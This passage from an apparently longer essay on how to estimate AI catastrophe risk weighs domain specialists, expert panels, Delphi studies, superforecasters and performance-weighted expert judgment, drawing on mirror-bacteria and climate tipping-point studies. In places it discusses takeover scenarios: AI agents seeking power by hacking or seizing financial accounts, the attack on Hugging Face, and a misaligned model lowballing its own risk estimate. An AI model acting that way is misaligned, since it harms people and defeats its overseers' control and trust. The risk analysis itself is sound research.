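A September 2025 workshop didn't settle the question either. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and they disagreed widely about how immune systems would respond to mirror organisms. They left open whether these organisms could survive in nature and how well they would compete with ordinary ones for nutrients. Some also raised the problem of survivorship bias, since biologists' data on how organisms fare in the wild come from organisms that exist today, while the fossil record is full of ones that failed.

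Researchers can at least narrow the disagreement by testing mirror molecules on immune cells or in animals, without making a whole mirror bacterium. They can test parts of the AI problem too, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. But immunologists have a well-supported theory of how bodies recognise bacteria, and nobody has a comparable theory of what aims an AI system will acquire in training.

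Adamala and colleagues thought mirror bacteria would bring few benefits that scientists couldn't get in other ways, so they didn't need a probability to recommend that nobody create them unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror bacteria. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the American government to start early on slow measures such as legislation and treaties.

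Vermeer drew the opposite conclusion from a similar finding. His team couldn't rule out extinction by AI either, but he opposes shutting down AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. The possibility of a catastrophe may be enough to justify giving up something of little value, but people will want to know how likely the catastrophe is before they give up something very valuable. They can't learn that from a range that runs from zero to some large figure.

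### Climate tipping points under assumed warming

Climate scientists have gone further and put numbers on their bounds. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked specialists about five drastic changes: collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a shift towards permanent El Niño conditions. Models and data were too poor to give reliable probabilities for any of them.

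The specialists answered between October 2005 and April 2006. They had to assume that warming above the 2000 temperature would follow a path to 2200 within one of three ranges, and judge whether it would trigger each change. The researchers encouraged the 52 participants to keep to their own areas of expertise. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43.

Each specialist gave a lower and an upper probability. These can be read as betting prices. Someone who answers 20% and 70% would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the change happens, and would sell one for no less than 70 cents. They wouldn't bet at prices in between. Someone who knows nothing can answer 0% and 100%.

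About a third of the probability ranges spanned at least 50 percentage points, and a few covered almost the whole scale. The answers were still informative, because with one exception, no specialist's figures fell as the assumed warming rose. The share of lower bounds set at zero dropped from 71% under low warming to 33% under medium and 10% under high.

Kriegler and colleagues then calculated a lower bound on the chance that warming would trigger at least one of the five changes, using the answers of the people who knew most about each.

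| Assumed warming above 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The cautious version gives each specialist between zero and twice the usual weight, using whichever weights make the result lowest. For example, if four specialists gave lower probabilities of 0, 10%, 50% and 60%, equal weights would give 30%. The cautious version would double the weight of the two lowest and ignore the others, which gives 5%.

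The upper bounds were close to 100% in every case but one, which had a bound of 86%. This is partly because the question asked about *at least one* change. The chance of at least one change can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, but it can be as high as all the chances added together. A list of separate routes to the same outcome can therefore give a useful lower bound. RAND's four conditions can give a useful upper bound instead, as can any list of necessary conditions, because an AI would need *all* of them.

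A range of 56% to 100% is wide, but it was enough to challenge the view that these changes were very unlikely. In one published assessment of climate damage, the chance of losing a quarter of the world's economic output at 6 °C of warming was only 6.8%. The range and the 6.8% figure aren't directly comparable, since nobody knew how much economic damage the changes would do.

These bounds are also less reliable than the arithmetic about warheads or survivors, because they summarise what specialists believed. Participation was voluntary, so people already worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. An earlier survey of 12 scientists gave broadly similar results for the Atlantic circulation, but five of them also answered Kriegler and colleagues' questions. A mistaken assumption shared by most of the field would probably have affected both surveys.

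Nobody can yet check the specialists' answers against outcomes. The warming paths run for almost two more centuries, and scientists may not be able to tell at the time that a slow collapse has begun. The mirror-bacteria assessment is also untested, and will remain so if governments follow its advice. These cases are good evidence that specialists can reason methodically about unprecedented events and identify the limits of their knowledge, but not that the resulting figures are accurate.

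The climate specialists also had an easier premise than anyone who estimates link 5. Scientists can measure temperature, and they have some evidence of how ice sheets behaved in earlier warm periods. Ice sheets also don't work around people's efforts to control them, as a misaligned AI might. Even so, Kriegler and colleagues note that some of the ranges may have been wide because each level of warming covered many possible temperature paths. "Highly capable, misaligned AI" covers a far greater variety of systems, so a careful specialist told nothing more might reasonably give a range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%.

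## Should each link still go to its matching discipline?

The most serious objection to the matching proposal is that much of specialists' data no longer applies in the scenarios where the AI premise matters most. A scholar of war who can say only that link 5 has a probability between nearly 0 and nearly 100% hasn't told the researcher much.

Matching also makes it harder to keep specialists thinking about the same AI. In the earlier example with weak, middling and strong systems, two specialists who pictured different systems produced an estimate of 0.9% instead of 9%. Even if they picture the same system, somebody has to judge how far the links' probabilities rise and fall together. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities make 10 pairs to consider, while ten make 45. Carlsmith's six links make 15 pairs, and splitting link 5 into five narrower links would raise this to 45.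 Many of these pairs belong to no single discipline. For example, a virologist has no special knowledge of whether an AI that is good at biology will also be good at hacking.

The proposal can also make guesses look like findings. If a risk assessment gives one figure from a political scientist and another from a virologist, readers will assume that each figure comes from research in that field. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence behind a risk model is poor. A coordinator can reduce this problem by publishing the basis for each figure, but can't supply the missing data.

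### What specialists still know

Even without their records, specialists know how things work in their fields. An epidemiologist knows what makes a virus hard to contain. A scholar of coups who has never studied AI will ask who controls the army's communications, which a machine learning researcher might not think to ask.

Even if specialists are poor judges of these questions, somebody has to answer them. A machine learning researcher has no data on wars between humans and AI either, and knows much less about war. Specialists' ignorance of AI may also be partly temporary, since Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI systems to become more widespread.

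Changing who answers could still change the total simply because the new respondents are less familiar with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If other disciplines are similar, giving links to virologists and historians would lower the estimate, and it would be hard to tell whether they knew something important about viruses and wars or just hadn't come across the arguments about AI.

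The defence therefore depends on how well anyone else forecasts. Virologists predicted novices' performance in a laboratory trial less accurately than superforecasters did, but that was a single trial.

### AI experts for every link

The simplest alternative is to put every question to people who study AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, comes close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered that survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

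In a later survey, which closed in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about several risks under written scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
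| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| The same, in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts also considered democratic backsliding. On the index the survey used, China and Russia are the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more would join them by 2040.

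A single panel with a written scenario avoids some of the problems of matching each link to a discipline, because everyone starts from the same description. But that description covers only the AI's capabilities, not its goals. The 10% figure therefore includes cases where people use AI as a weapon as well as cases where AI systems pursue their own aims, so it isn't an estimate of link 5.

The 10% is also hard to use in a chain, which needs the probability of rapid progress as well. The panel instead estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that each scenario fitted best. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. A forecaster could be sure of that 23% and still think rapid progress very unlikely, so multiplying 23% by 10% gives a figure with no clear meaning. According to a critic's note under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute reworded its report after people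 pointed this out.

The cybercrime forecasts show where a specialist might help. Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about $10 billion to nearly $21 billion. If they keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $84 billion in 2031, which is more than the median expert expected even under rapid progress. Three years is a short record, and the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a criminologist or an insurer would be better placed to identify them. Political scientists, who have studied how democracies fail, might also help, but the Wave 2 report doesn't list them among the panel's groups.

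AI experts should have an advantage in forecasting AI itself, but they disagree a good deal with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Asking one expert per link would hide much of that disagreement, whatever the expert's discipline.

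### One broad panel

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a broad panel with some matching of experts to risks. Its 272 experts said which of the 24 risks they knew about and estimated the severity of only those. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people can't interpret. But everyone had to have worked or published on AI risk, so an epidemiologist who had done neither couldn't take part.

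The study's categories partly separate AI as a tool from AI as an actor. The experts' average estimate of catastrophic harm within five years was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, where a human uses the AI, and about 17% for AI that pursues its own goals. They disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment, than about risks with a record, such as cybercrime, as one would expect if expertise mostly consists of knowing past cases.

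These percentages are hard to compare with LEAP's. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could be a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or the collapse of democratic norms, all far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. LEAP's closest question concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance of happening by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

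Part of the difference may arise because the Delphi figures are means, which a few high answers can raise, and because they include harms that LEAP's question leaves out. But the study acknowledges that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried, especially about the risks they have chosen to study. The matching proposal could partly avoid this bias by recruiting epidemiologists or historians of war who didn't choose their careers because of AI.

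The Delphi study gives each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but doesn't estimate the chance that at least one happens. Treating the risks as independent would put that chance at 1 − 0.9¹⁸ or higher, which is at least about 85%. The study warns against this kind of reading because the risks are probably correlated. Even if one panel estimates every risk, someone still has to work out how to combine the estimates.

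### Superforecasters

The best test of superforecasters against domain experts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited. It had 169 participants and 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers.

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. On this evidence, combining forecasts seems to matter more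 than whether the forecasters are specialists or superforecasters.

AI progress was an exception. On four questions about AI benchmarks and mathematics competitions, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

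Domain experts may have been more accurate than superforecasters about AI because they expect more of new technology, rather than because of their expertise. The same tendency would explain why they were less accurate on two climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did.

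Forecasts of AI progress have since improved, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its AI premise. The median forecast for it was 20 percentage points too low.

Underestimating AI progress mainly affects link 1. It could also affect link 5 if forecasters who expect slow progress picture a weak AI even when told to assume a strong one. Listening only to the most accurate forecasters can't correct for this, because short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

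Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered language models as another substitute for specialists, since they are cheap and can answer every question. They seem a poor choice for link 5, because an AI system would be estimating the danger of systems like itself, and a misaligned one might have a reason to give a low figure.

### Describing the AI more precisely

Outside AI itself, no alternative clearly beats the specialists, so it makes sense to consider how much better procedures could help them. The easiest improvement is a shared written description of the AI. It should cover what the system can do, how many copies exist, what they can reach, what they are trying to achieve and what defences people have.

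A description can remove only some of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence and found that different definitions explained part of the spread. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still often reached very different conclusions.

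Writers of such descriptions also have to decide how advanced the AI should be. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) complained that even LEAP's slowest scenario was extremely ambitious. The complaint is reasonable if forecasters must pick the likeliest scenario, because those who expect less progress have no scenario to pick. It matters much less for a conditional estimate, since a specialist doesn't have to believe the scenario will happen.

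It also helps to ask for separate estimates at several levels of AI ability, as Murray and colleagues did. Their experts disagreed more at higher levels, which is useful to know because it shows where the experts' knowledge begins to run out.

### Testing the specialists

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that gives better judges more influence. Experts answer the questions being studied and also test questions from their own field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. In one American study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Each expert gave a middle estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the truth.

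The researchers score the experts in two ways. *Statistical accuracy* measures whether the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as it should. For example, if an expert's 90% ranges really had a 90% chance of containing the truth, the chance of missing five or more answers out of ten would be only about 1 in 600. *Informativeness* is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is too low get no weight.

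Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 studies. They calculated weights from most of the test questions in each study and checked the results on the rest. Weighting by performance did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions, and performance weighting did better in 42. The gain came from narrower ranges, while statistical accuracy fell slightly. Cooke has an interest in the method's success, but the method has a long record and the data are public.

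Cooke and colleagues also warn against averaging the ends of experts' ranges on any panel. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions keeps both possibilities. In the beef study, 200 samples had tested positive. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200.

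Test questions for link 5 are hard to find because they need known answers, and there has been no conflict with a highly capable, misaligned AI. A scholar of war could be tested on past wars, but a good score would only show skill at judging wars between humans. The method always assumes that skill carries over from the test questions to the real ones because, as Colson and Cooke note, researchers rarely observe the answers to the real ones. That assumption is much safer between beef and other foods than between human armies and AI.

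Researchers could write somewhat better questions by asking specialists to predict experimental results they haven't seen, such as how many novices will succeed in the next laboratory trial or how often a new model will do serious harm in a simulated network. Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident produced figures of this kind. Security specialists who could predict such figures would deserve more weight on link 4, though these tests still involve weaker systems than link 5 assumes.

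### Questions that resolve sooner

Researchers can also look for early events that should change a specialist's estimate. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what events would substantially change their estimates of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

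A question is useful only if it has a possible answer that is reasonably likely and would change the estimate substantially. Suppose a specialist puts the probability of a catastrophe at 2%. One event would raise this estimate to 20%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Another has a 20% chance, and would raise the estimate to 6% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. Learning whether the second event happened would move the estimate by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with less than 0.04 points for the first.

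Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions on a measure that follows the same principle. The questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Another is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has sought power, for instance by hacking or taking control of financial accounts. The attack on Hugging Face resembles the second event, but would count only if stopping the agents cost that much.

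The ninefold figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight raters. The interviewed experts were also all highly worried about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion. Still, the method suits the matching proposal, because political scientists are well placed to say which restrictions on voting or movement would be early signs of lost control, even if they can't estimate the chance that control will be lost.

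### Sorting the links

A good estimate of even one link can improve the overall estimate. Suppose two links could each be anywhere from 15% to 75%, the range that covered the middle half of security practitioners' answers about loss of control. Their product could then be anywhere from about 2% (0.15 × 0.15) to about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), a 25-fold spread compared with a fivefold spread for each link. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, they will often partly cancel. But if both specialists imagine an AI that is too weak, both errors will push the overall estimate down.

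Suppose a discipline can narrow one link to between 30% and 40%. The product then ranges from 4.5% to 30%, less than a sevenfold spread. So it seems worth matching any link, or part of a link, with a discipline that can narrow it, even if the other links remain very uncertain. The table sorts Carlsmith's links by whether a discipline can narrow them, and divides link 5 into parts.

| Link or part of a link | Who should answer | Reason |
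|---|---|---|
| **A discipline can estimate it** | | |
| Link 1: APS systems become feasible | Machine learning researchers | They can build a forecasting record on AI milestones, though dates as far off as 2070 are much harder |
| Link 2: strong incentives to build them | Economists | Firms and governments make the decision, and there is a long record of automation |
| Link 5: deaths from a specified virus | Epidemiologists | Once the virus is spreading, transmission doesn't depend on who released it |
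| Link 5: governments agree on a joint response to a specified attack | Political scientists | The people deciding are human, and there are records of past crises |
| **A discipline can only bound it** | | |
| Link 5: specified weapons are enough to defeat humanity | Physicists, biologists and military analysts | Physical limits apply to any attacker, but people may surrender long before those limits matter |
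| Link 5: AI can do without human workers by a given date | Engineers | They can estimate the earliest date, but not whether an AI would wait for it |
| **It needs joint work with AI researchers** | | |
| Link 3: safe systems are much harder to build | Scholars of organisations and regulation | The difficulty is technical, but whether firms would deploy unsafe systems is not |
| Link 4: misaligned power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | Security specialists | Training affects how often AI seeks power, and defences affect how much damage it does |
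| Link 5: AI tries to take power and outplans its opponents | Scholars of war and security specialists | The answer depends on the AI's aims and abilities as well as human defences |
| Link 6: disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Moral philosophers | How bad the outcome is depends partly on what the AI wants |

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, economists have studied many firms that automated, but none deciding whether to build a system that might take power. Link 5 appears in all three groups, so no single discipline should answer all of it.

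A bound may be enough for some decisions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a regulator setting a safety threshold may need a cautious upper bound, while a regulator choosing between precautions may only need to know which reduces the risk more. Two risk models can give very different totals and still rank the precautions in the same order.

For the links that need joint work, AI researchers and domain specialists would have to talk to each other instead of making separate estimates. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, AI researchers could find the agents' odd motive in their written reasoning, but a security specialist would know better how quickly an ordinary company could detect and stop the intrusion.
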